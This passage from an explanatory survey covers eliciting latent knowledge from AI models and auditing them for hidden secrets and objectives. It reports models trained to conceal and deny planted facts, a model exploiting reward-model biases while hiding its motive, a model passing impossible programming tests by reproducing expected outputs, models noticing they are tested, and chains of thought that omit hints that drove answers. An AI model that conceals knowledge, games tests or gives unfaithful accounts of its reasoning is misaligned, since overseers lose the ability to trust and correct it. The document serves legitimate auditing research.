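where x runs over the training cases, J(x) is the judge's answer, and ℓ is 0 if the two answers match and 1 if they differ. A perfect human simulator always gives the judge's answer, so its score is 0 on any set of cases whatever. The direct translator gives the true answer, assuming that the predictor has the facts right, so its score equals the number of cases the judge got wrong. If the judge made no mistakes, that is 0 as well.

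A thousand more cases of the same kind would leave both scores at 0. Equal scores don't determine which reporter training will find, and Christiano and colleagues say the answer isn't obvious. Harder cases make things worse. If the fourth row went into the training data with the judge's mistaken "Yes", the direct translator would score 1 and the human simulator would still score 0, so training would favour the human simulator.

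### Remedies and counterexamples

The rest of their report is written as a game. A "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal, even if the situation is unlikely.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the judges, and label the results herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. A judge who thinks of three others will see nothing wrong. The label comes from the operator, who knows what she did, so a reporter that imitates the judge gets the case wrong.

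The breaker answers with a better simulator, which imitates a person who checks for all hundred flaws and so also matches the operator's labels. The simulator would still miss an attack that relied on something no person understands, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in the camera's transistors that corrupts its memory, and no operator could have put that attack in the training data.

People could respond by learning more, with other AI systems to help them do the science. The operator could then stage and label more sophisticated attacks. But Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor, because otherwise developers would be tempted to go without it. Producing an explanation that people can follow may take much more computation than training a network to predict something. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's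 system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the explanations lag behind the predictions, a reporter that imitates the best-informed person available will pass every test and miss whatever that person doesn't understand.

The next group of proposals leaves the data alone and penalises features that the human simulator is likely to have. The simulator has to run through a whole chain of human reasoning to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator may only need to look something up, so a penalty on computation might favour the translator. The breaker replies that the computation needed for translation can grow with the predictor, while the computation needed to imitate a person stays about the same. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, working out whether they form a diamond could take longer than guessing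 what a person would say.

Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones. The predictor has already done the hard inference and the translator can reuse it, so some training data may give the translator a lasting advantage. They suggest adding a consistency check. If two cases are almost identical but people could notice the tampering in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is suspicious. A bad reporter could learn to pass such checks, but that might take more computation than answering honestly. They say their own argument against this proposal is far from conclusive.

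The Alignment Research Center later discussed more ideas from other researchers. One was to have an AI design extra sensors or experiments that would expose tampering. Another was to exploit similarities between hidden tampering and tampering that people can see. The center gave at least one counterexample to each.

### A search for truth without labels

All these difficulties arise because the reporter can imitate a human judge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without the judge by using contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels.

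For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they ran a language model on two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". They recorded the activations for both and subtracted the average of each group, so that the probe couldn't simply learn which word came last. The probe turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training looks for the probe that minimises the average over all questions of

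[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gives 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises such uncertainty. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. When both probabilities are 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25. The loss is zero whether the probe gives 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so the method can sort answers into two groups but cannot determine which group is true.

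Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The 71.2% is slightly inflated, because Burns and colleagues decided which group to call "true" by picking whichever choice scored better on the test questions.

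A second test was more like the vault example. The prompt began with wrongly answered questions, meant to make the model give wrong answers too. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the misleading examples had little effect on most of the models, so this evidence comes from a single model.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves in a few lines that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition. Let h be any yes-or-no property of the questions, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains the letter k. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term becomes [h − h]² = 0. In the second term, one of the two probabilities is always 0, so the minimum is 0. The loss is therefore as low as possible, although the probe in the example detects only whether the question contains the letter k.

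The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the DeepMind researchers tested whether training finds them. They had a large model, Chinchilla, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probe's accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and in many runs it separated the two words perfectly.

Another experiment added a character called Alice, with a random opinion of each review. The probe learned to predict Alice's opinion, so it acted as a human simulator even though no human judge had any part in training it. The prompt somewhat favored this result, because it also said that Alice was an expert and that everyone copied her answers. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where a similarly clear result required Alice to state her view more emphatically and repeat it several times.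 Even so, a model that has learned from human writing represents many human opinions, and the loss function doesn't distinguish them from facts.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness to the step that subtracts the averages. This step removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the answer word. Contrast-consistent search then depends on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

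### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A real version of the vault would be a poor test bed because nobody could check the reporter's answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used questions with known answers instead. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each one learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake if it mentioned Bob. In the addition set, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it would call 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

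The main test was set up like the vault example. The researchers trained a probe only on Alice's easiest questions, which people could check, and then applied it to Bob's hardest ones. On Alice's prompts, the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so the probe could learn to read either one. The two differ on Bob's prompts, so testing there shows which one the probe learned.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe closed:

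recovered = (AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. On average the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap. When the new questions were no harder than the training ones, the share closed was 89%. The best probe was a supervised one that saw both the "true" and the "false" version of each question. Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap. That fell to 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, including the hard ones without labels, though learning from such questions was supposed to be its advantage.

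In the network's middle layers, probes mostly continued to give the right answer on Bob's prompts, as a direct translator would. In later layers, some followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe worked nearly as well as at the best layer. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

They also tried a detector that only raises an alarm. It learned what a probe's readings normally look like across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. An owner with such an alarm could reject a plan without finding out what was wrong with it. The detector did worse on the three question sets where the models behaved much the same for both characters, which suggests that it was responding to more than the name "Bob".

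These are the most encouraging results on the problem, but the setting is easier than the vault. The models already had most of the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning changed them only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues let fine-tuning change all the weights, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, whereas a human simulator would need a detailed picture of what people believe. Other researchers have since planted single facts instead of rules. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted a secret word.

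### Attempts from 2026

Some newer work tries to make use of the human simulator. If a model gives the answer its judge would approve of, developers could tell it to imagine a better judge. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator, including the evaluator's faults, to each training example. After training, they give the model a description it never saw in training, of an evaluator without those faults.

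In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on slanted political articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for "UNBIASED" ones. Another model graded 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 82.0% for the original model. The labels prevented about half of the drop caused by training on slanted articles.

The other experiment used a fact that the model almost certainly knew. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Training rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, and the label stated how strongly. When the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs; the method worked in six and failed in three.

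Harris and colleagues present eliciting latent knowledge as a motivation, but neither experiment tests it directly. They did not examine what the models represented internally, and people could check all the answers. ARC's counterexample to the human operator also applies here, because a model might interpret "ideal evaluator" as an extremely careful person, who would still miss the attack on the transistors.

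*Split Personality Training* (2026) is closer to the original idea of a reporter. It trains a second persona inside the model, which can draw on the model's internal states and describe them in words. Earlier methods trained a separate decoder to do this. The persona still has to learn from examples, so we still don't know what it will do when its trainers can't judge the answer.

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim. Its method finds internal features associated with an answer, checks that strengthening them makes the answer more likely, and then strengthens them to get the model to output it. The paper reports an average accuracy of 84.7%, 6.2 points higher than contrast-consistent search.

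There are good reasons to doubt that this is elicitation. The method takes the correct answer as an input, compares it with the wrong ones to find features, and keeps those that make the correct answer more probable. Getting the model to give that answer is then little evidence of what the model knew, and an owner who doesn't know whether her diamond is safe couldn't use the method.

The paper's definition of latent knowledge is also too weak. It requires only that some weighted sum of the activations ranks the right answer above the others, and it lets the weights differ from question to question. With four candidate answers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, there will almost always be weights that rank any given answer first, even a wrong one. The figures are also inconsistent. The six results that Park and colleagues list for their method average 83.4%, and their results for contrast-consistent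 search average 74.0%, not the 78.5% they state.

### Is there a separate problem here?

One critic argues from logic that the problem reduces to one of two others. Training a reporter means searching for an interpretation of the predictor's numbers that makes the judge's answers true. A large network allows many such interpretations, including absurd ones in which "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of eggs. Speakers of a foreign language correct a learner's mistakes, but the predictor provides no such corrections. So even a guarantee that the reporter translates faithfully under its own interpretation would not be enough.

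On this view, developers can either aim at the truth about the vault, which means automating science, or aim at what the predictor represents, which means automating interpretability research. The critic prefers the second and suggests training the reporter to imitate experts who can interpret parts of the network, ideally while the predictor is still small and simple. The reporter would also learn the experts' mistakes, and the experts can't yet interpret much of the network.

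The two aims differ when the predictor is wrong. A reporter meant to tell the truth would correct the predictor's mistakes, while one meant to report what the predictor knows would repeat them. Christiano and colleagues chose the second aim, since they ask only that the model not give an answer it knows to be worse than another. They hope to avoid having to understand each network in detail. If some general penalty, such as one on computation, reliably favoured the direct translator, developers could use it without knowing how a particular predictor works, and the problem would not reduce to interpretability. Nobody has found such a penalty or shown that none can exist.

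Researchers also disagree about the standard of proof. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor works internally. They fear that a method suited to today's systems could fail soon after systems surpass people, with little warning and little time to replace it. The strict standard also saves them time, because they can reject an idea on paper faster than they could test it.

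Critics reply that the standard rules out methods that may well work. Training changes a network step by step, so the resulting reporter depends on where the network starts and is not necessarily the one with the best score among all possible reporters. A predictor already has an internal representation of the diamond, so rewarding answers that are usually correct might connect that representation to the output. If so, developers would not need a judge who is never wrong.

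The experiments partly support each side. The probes that kept giving correct answers in Bob's prompts learned to read the truth when the training data allowed either solution, as the critics would expect. The probe that learned Alice's opinion of the films did not. Neither experiment involved a model that knew more than the people testing it, which is the case that worries ARC. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

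## Secrets planted in models to test methods of extraction

Mallen and colleagues could score their probes because they knew the right answer to every question they put to their quirky models. Other researchers make sure they know the right answer by planting a secret. They train a model to act on a fact without stating it in its answers, then count how often somebody who doesn't know the fact can work it out. Because the researchers know the secret, they can tell whether a method found it, missed it or gave a wrong answer.

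Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Its secret is closer to Žižek's kind of unknown known than to the cyclist's, because the model could easily write the fact down but has been trained not to.

### A word that the model hints at but never says

Taboo is a party game in which one player describes a word without saying it. Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play the describer, each with its own secret word from a list of common English nouns. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which a user asks for hints or guesses wrongly over three to five turns. The secret word does not appear in these conversations or in the prompt, so a copy could learn its word, such as "smile", only from what the hints had in common.

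The researchers then looked for the word in the activations, starting with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to a vector from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where h is the earlier vector, norm rescales it, W is the matrix that the model uses to produce one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The output is roughly what the model would write next if it stopped computing at that layer.

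In the "smile" copy, the probability of "smile" rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, often at small words such as "a" and "the", and fell again before the model wrote its next word. Cywiński and colleagues therefore read layer 32 in every copy. They averaged each token's probability over the whole response, discarded the tokens the model had written (since the secret can't be one of them) and guessed the token with the highest average.

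Their second tool, a sparse autoencoder, splits an activation vector into parts. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as a sum,

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_n d_n,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. Training pushes most of the a's to zero, so only a few features describe any one vector, and people can often put a name to what a feature responds to. The autoencoder in this study had about 16,000 features. While the "smile" copy gave hints, feature 9936, which corresponds to smiling, was strongly active at many tokens. The researchers picked the most active features and looked up the matching tokens.

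The table gives the results of ten attempts per copy. "Forced continuation" means the model has to continue a text that someone else began.

| Method | Copies whose word came up at least once | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Forced continuation, before any play | 15% | 2% |
| Forced continuation, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
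| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Both tools did much better than direct questions, but reading the hints worked better still. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight, because a model concealing a harmful objective would not give clues to it. That is reasonable, but since reading the hints worked best, the game can't show that anyone needs to look inside the model. A secret of exactly one token also suits the logit lens, which outputs one token at a time.

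### Three secrets and a small auditor

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, published that October, Cywiński and colleagues used three kinds of secret:

- **A secret word.** These are new Taboo models, with the words "gold", "moon" and "flag".
- **A secret instruction.** The prompt contains an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, without revealing it.
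- **The user's gender.** Gemma 2 9B learned from questions about matters such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a woman, or always a man. It also learned to deny having any idea of the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For instance, they asked a Taboo model to give hints for a word of its choice, which would keep being the secret word if the model had learned it. The models scored about as well on such tasks as the original model did when the prompt stated the secret.

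A second, smaller model then acted as auditor. It was given one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus whatever an extraction method had produced, and told what kind of secret to guess. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, of which only the best counted. A method's score is the increase in the auditor's success rate over its rate with the exchange alone.

For the sparse autoencoder, the researchers changed how they chose features because some are active in almost any text. They multiplied a feature's average activity in the response by log(1/d), where d is the share of all text in which the feature is active. Suppose one feature has an average activity of 10 but is active in half of all text, and another has an average of 4 but is active in only one token in a thousand. With natural logarithms, the first scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 and the second 4 × 6.9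 = 27.6, so the auditor sees the rarer one.

In ordinary exchanges, where the model was using its secret, information from its activations helped the auditor in most settings. The same information from the original model, before any secret was planted, did not help, except that the original Llama could already decode some Base64. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of features.

The results were different when the exchange was a direct demand for the secret followed by a refusal. Prompting methods that had the model continue a prepared text, or write the user's side of the conversation, let the auditor identify the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. Methods that read activations beat the baseline in those two settings but did less well than prompting. A model can refuse without using the secret, and then its activations may contain little trace of it. No method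 worked well on the secret word. The best activation method identified it only 4% of the time, compared with 52% for the instruction.

An earlier draft had reported much better results than that 4% for the activation methods on the secret word. The researchers had trained the models for that draft on little besides the game, so the secret left an unrealistically strong mark on the activations. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data for the revised version, the advantage disappeared. The 20 copies from May were also trained on the game alone, so their rates for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder are probably too high.

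### Audits for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted a motive rather than a single fact such as a word or a gender. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the language model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal its reason for doing so.

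Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Access to the training data seems to have mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this audit relied on it. In a later version, AI agents replaced the teams. They succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly to search the training data for incriminating passages. Outside auditors rarely have such data, and usually can't see a new model's activations either.

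Human teams can play this game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a repeatable version, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, either by imitating discreet answers alone or with an added penalty for confessing. Together, these combinations produced 56 models.

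The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Forced continuation and similar prompting tools made no difference when the agent had to write the inputs itself. When a helper model wrote many varied inputs, the success rate rose to between 52% and 58%.

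Tools that read or alter activations did worse than that, and their value depended on how the model had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the secret from documents and learned by imitation to keep it. They lowered the rate by almost four points for models whose training had penalised confessions. The hardest models had been trained with both example conversations and the penalty, and no tool of any kind improved on plain conversation with them by more than 2.1 points.

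*AuditBench* also shows that information can be extracted from a model and still not be used. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely reproduced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool added a vector to the model's activations to steer it towards honesty. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Their success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below their rate with no tool.

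### Putting activations into words

Tokens and features still need interpreting, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, let a model take another model's activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, where the oracle's own activation vector is h, they add a vector v from the model under study:

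h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, so the added part is always as long as h. The oracle practised on about a million examples with known answers. It had to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts and predict the words before or after a passage, using only the activations. Its training included no model with a planted secret.

On the three secrets from October 2025, the oracle did better than every earlier method based on activations. It named the secret word 21% of the time and the instruction 59% of the time, though prompting still did better on the instruction. In another test, the studied models had learned six facts about each of 100 invented people, and the oracle had to give a fact using only activations recorded while the model read the person's name. It was right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

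The oracle's answers about the secret word, the instruction and the invented people were wrong 41% to 86% of the time. The user's gender, with only two possible answers, was easier, and even an oracle trained on less varied data got it right 91% of the time. The 86% error rate may be partly due to the models the oracle was reading. They answered open questions about the invented people correctly over 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, which suggests they had not learned the facts very firmly.

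An error rate like this would be less of a problem if the oracle indicated when it was uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because they never trained it to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence doesn't reflect signs of uncertainty in the activations.

Training an oracle on the model it will audit can make it worse at finding that model's secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports tests on Taboo models based on Qwen3-8B. With cooperative Taboo models, trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it in 71% of cases, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret word in only 35%.

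Yet probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. The oracles, which were meant to surface unknown knowns, therefore had one themselves. They probably learned to disregard the word because it was present throughout their training but was hardly ever the answer to a question.

An oracle also needs somebody to ask the right question. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does not. One model, the verbalizer V, turns an activation vector into a short text, and another, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the vector from the text alone. They train together to reduce the average error

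L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The researchers score the result by comparing L with the error from always guessing the average vector. A score of 0 means no improvement on that guess, and 1 means perfect recovery. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not reward true or even readable text. The verbalizer writes readable English because it starts out by imitating summaries in which Claude guesses what a model might be "thinking" at the end of a passage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested the effect of this start by using implausible statements instead. The resulting autoencoder recovered activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that the descriptions are true.

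Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer made false claims at "a substantial rate", which did not fall as training went on. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Its claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. But these checks concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against that text, so they don't establish how often the verbalizer is wrong about what the model believes.

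In the hidden-objective audit, agents equipped with a natural language autoencoder could trace the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of reward-model biases without seeing the training data. The autoencoder's own training text did not include the invented documents either, but its weights started as a copy of the audited model's, so they already contained some of what that model had learned. An autoencoder attached to a later layer described individual biases but never mentioned reward models. The grading also favoured the researchers' method, perhaps fairly, because they had extended the rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

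### Secrets that nobody planted for research

Researchers who plant a secret in a model usually change little else about it. This can make the secret easier to find, as the discarded first results on the secret word showed. An oracle found the word in 94% of cases for Bersia and Gaintseva and 21% for Karvonen and colleagues. The difference may be partly because Karvonen and colleagues' models had trained mostly on ordinary conversation, though the two studies also used different models and prompts.

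Planted secrets are also recent, usually added in a short burst of training at the very end, whereas a model learns most of what it knows over a much longer process and may store it in a more scattered way. The auditor in these tests knows that there is a secret, and often what type it is. Somebody examining an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so a false alarm takes as much of her attention as a discovery.

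Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used models whose secrets came from censorship by their developers rather than from an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but sometimes give correct ones, so they evidently have at least some of the knowledge. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions and built their test from 90 of those that Qwen3 answered least accurately. From the answers of an uncensored model of similar ability, they collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain.

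Much of what worked on planted secrets worked on censored models too. Forced continuation, examples of truthful answers, and further training on honesty about unrelated subjects all made the models more accurate. The best techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No technique got rid of all the false answers. When asked whether its own answer was true, a censored model detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. Gekhman and colleagues similarly found that models were better at checking answers about obscure facts, such as those about the Volvo B58, than at producing them.

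This is better evidence than another planted word would be, but the researchers still had an answer key and knew which subjects to ask about. They also chose questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers, which favours knowledge that the model already reveals some of the time. Qwen may never have learned some of the 1,500 facts, so failing to extract a fact doesn't necessarily mean that the model is withholding it.

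Without an answer key, researchers can only check whether a method's readings move in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's recognition that it is being tested, which matters because a model may behave better under test. They applied their autoencoder to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 sets of test tasks. In ten sets, the readings showed signs of this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in its responses. Only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work showed such signs, and both were conversations about designing tests. More realistic wording lowered the readings or left them unchanged. The researchers conclude that the readings can rank tests against each other but can't measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

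In another case, researchers found evidence to check the autoencoder's descriptions against only afterwards. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a question in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language long before it began to use the language itself. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. However, they had a strange reply to start from. If an unknown known never showed in a model's behaviour, an auditor would have no reason to choose one transcript over another, and the autoencoder takes too much compute to run on all of them.

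## Explanations that leave out what produced the answer

When researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method children learn at school. The researchers had also traced the calculation inside the model and found that it had used a different method.

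Two calculations ran in parallel to add 36 and 59. One combined something near 36 with something near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. The other found the exact last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92, with no step that corresponds to carrying a 1.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trace a calculation by replacing part of a network with an easier-to-read stand-in trained to approximate the original. They then graph which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Since the graph describes the stand-in, it could be wrong about the real model, so the Anthropic researchers also intervened on the model itself. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in texts that don't mention addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To supply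 the year, the model has to add 36 to a year ending in 9, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction became 1998, as it should if this feature sets the last digit.

That experiment confirms only the last-digit step, and in a different text. The graph may also have missed other calculations, perhaps something like carrying. Still, Claude's explanation left out both calculations the researchers did find.

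This is probably because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1, and to do sums by whatever internal method gave correct answers. Unlike a cyclist who knows she can't describe how she balances, Claude gave a fluent explanation without acknowledging that it couldn't describe its method.

In this case the explanation came after the answer. Many newer models write a chain of thought before answering and can use it to work out the answer, which is a better reason to trust it. Researchers often do trust it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

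### Counting the hints that go unmentioned

Tracing is too laborious to use on every answer, so researchers also test explanations without examining the model's internals. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They took tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems that are hard for language models, and biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning gave other grounds. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, accepts that this rules out the simplest account, in which the question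 produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint in a question while demonstrably using one.

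Those two models are now old. Young (2026) tested 12 models with public weights in *Lie to Me*, which is also the source for the two percentages above. Several of the models were released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong option. One kind, which only moved that option to the top of the list, rarely changed an answer, and Young left it out of the main count. The table shows the other five.

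| Hint | What the model read | Answers that switched | Hint disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had picked this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert | A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list this option as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Stolen key | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

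The disclosure rate is

D = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers).

Testing 12 models on 498 questions with five kinds of hint gave 29,880 hinted runs. In 10,276 of them, the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. It acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 7,161 of those cases, so D = 7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%. In the other 3,115, about one hinted run in ten, it didn't. The overall rate gives more weight to the hints that models followed most often, which were also the ones they disclosed most. If each kind of hint counted equally, the rate would be 63%.

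The earlier rates of 25% and 39% and the later 70% don't show that disclosure has risen, because the studies aren't directly comparable. When Young retested DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure for the same model. The hints were more explicit this time, the judge may have been more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model. Comparisons within Young's study are safer. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and in both families with an older and a newer model, the newer one disclosed more. Model size made little difference.

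The rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. For the figures above, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. With this method, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the expert hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Many chains of thought evidently mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent work. The method also changes the ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other.

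People who use these models may see only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the chain of thought does. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short reply has little room for anything else, so Young's conclusion that models suppress the acknowledgement may be too strong. Either way, the user misses information that the model had already written down.

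Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models for contradictory answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer that river A is longer than river B, then answer that B is longer than A when the question is reversed, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't have determined the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but still failed some.

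### Whether an omission makes the account false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse a false explanation with an incomplete one. A network does a huge number of things at once, and any account of it in sentences has to leave most of them out. If a missing hint is just a matter of selection, it should turn up when the model explains itself several times. So for each question they took many samples in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint:

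faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

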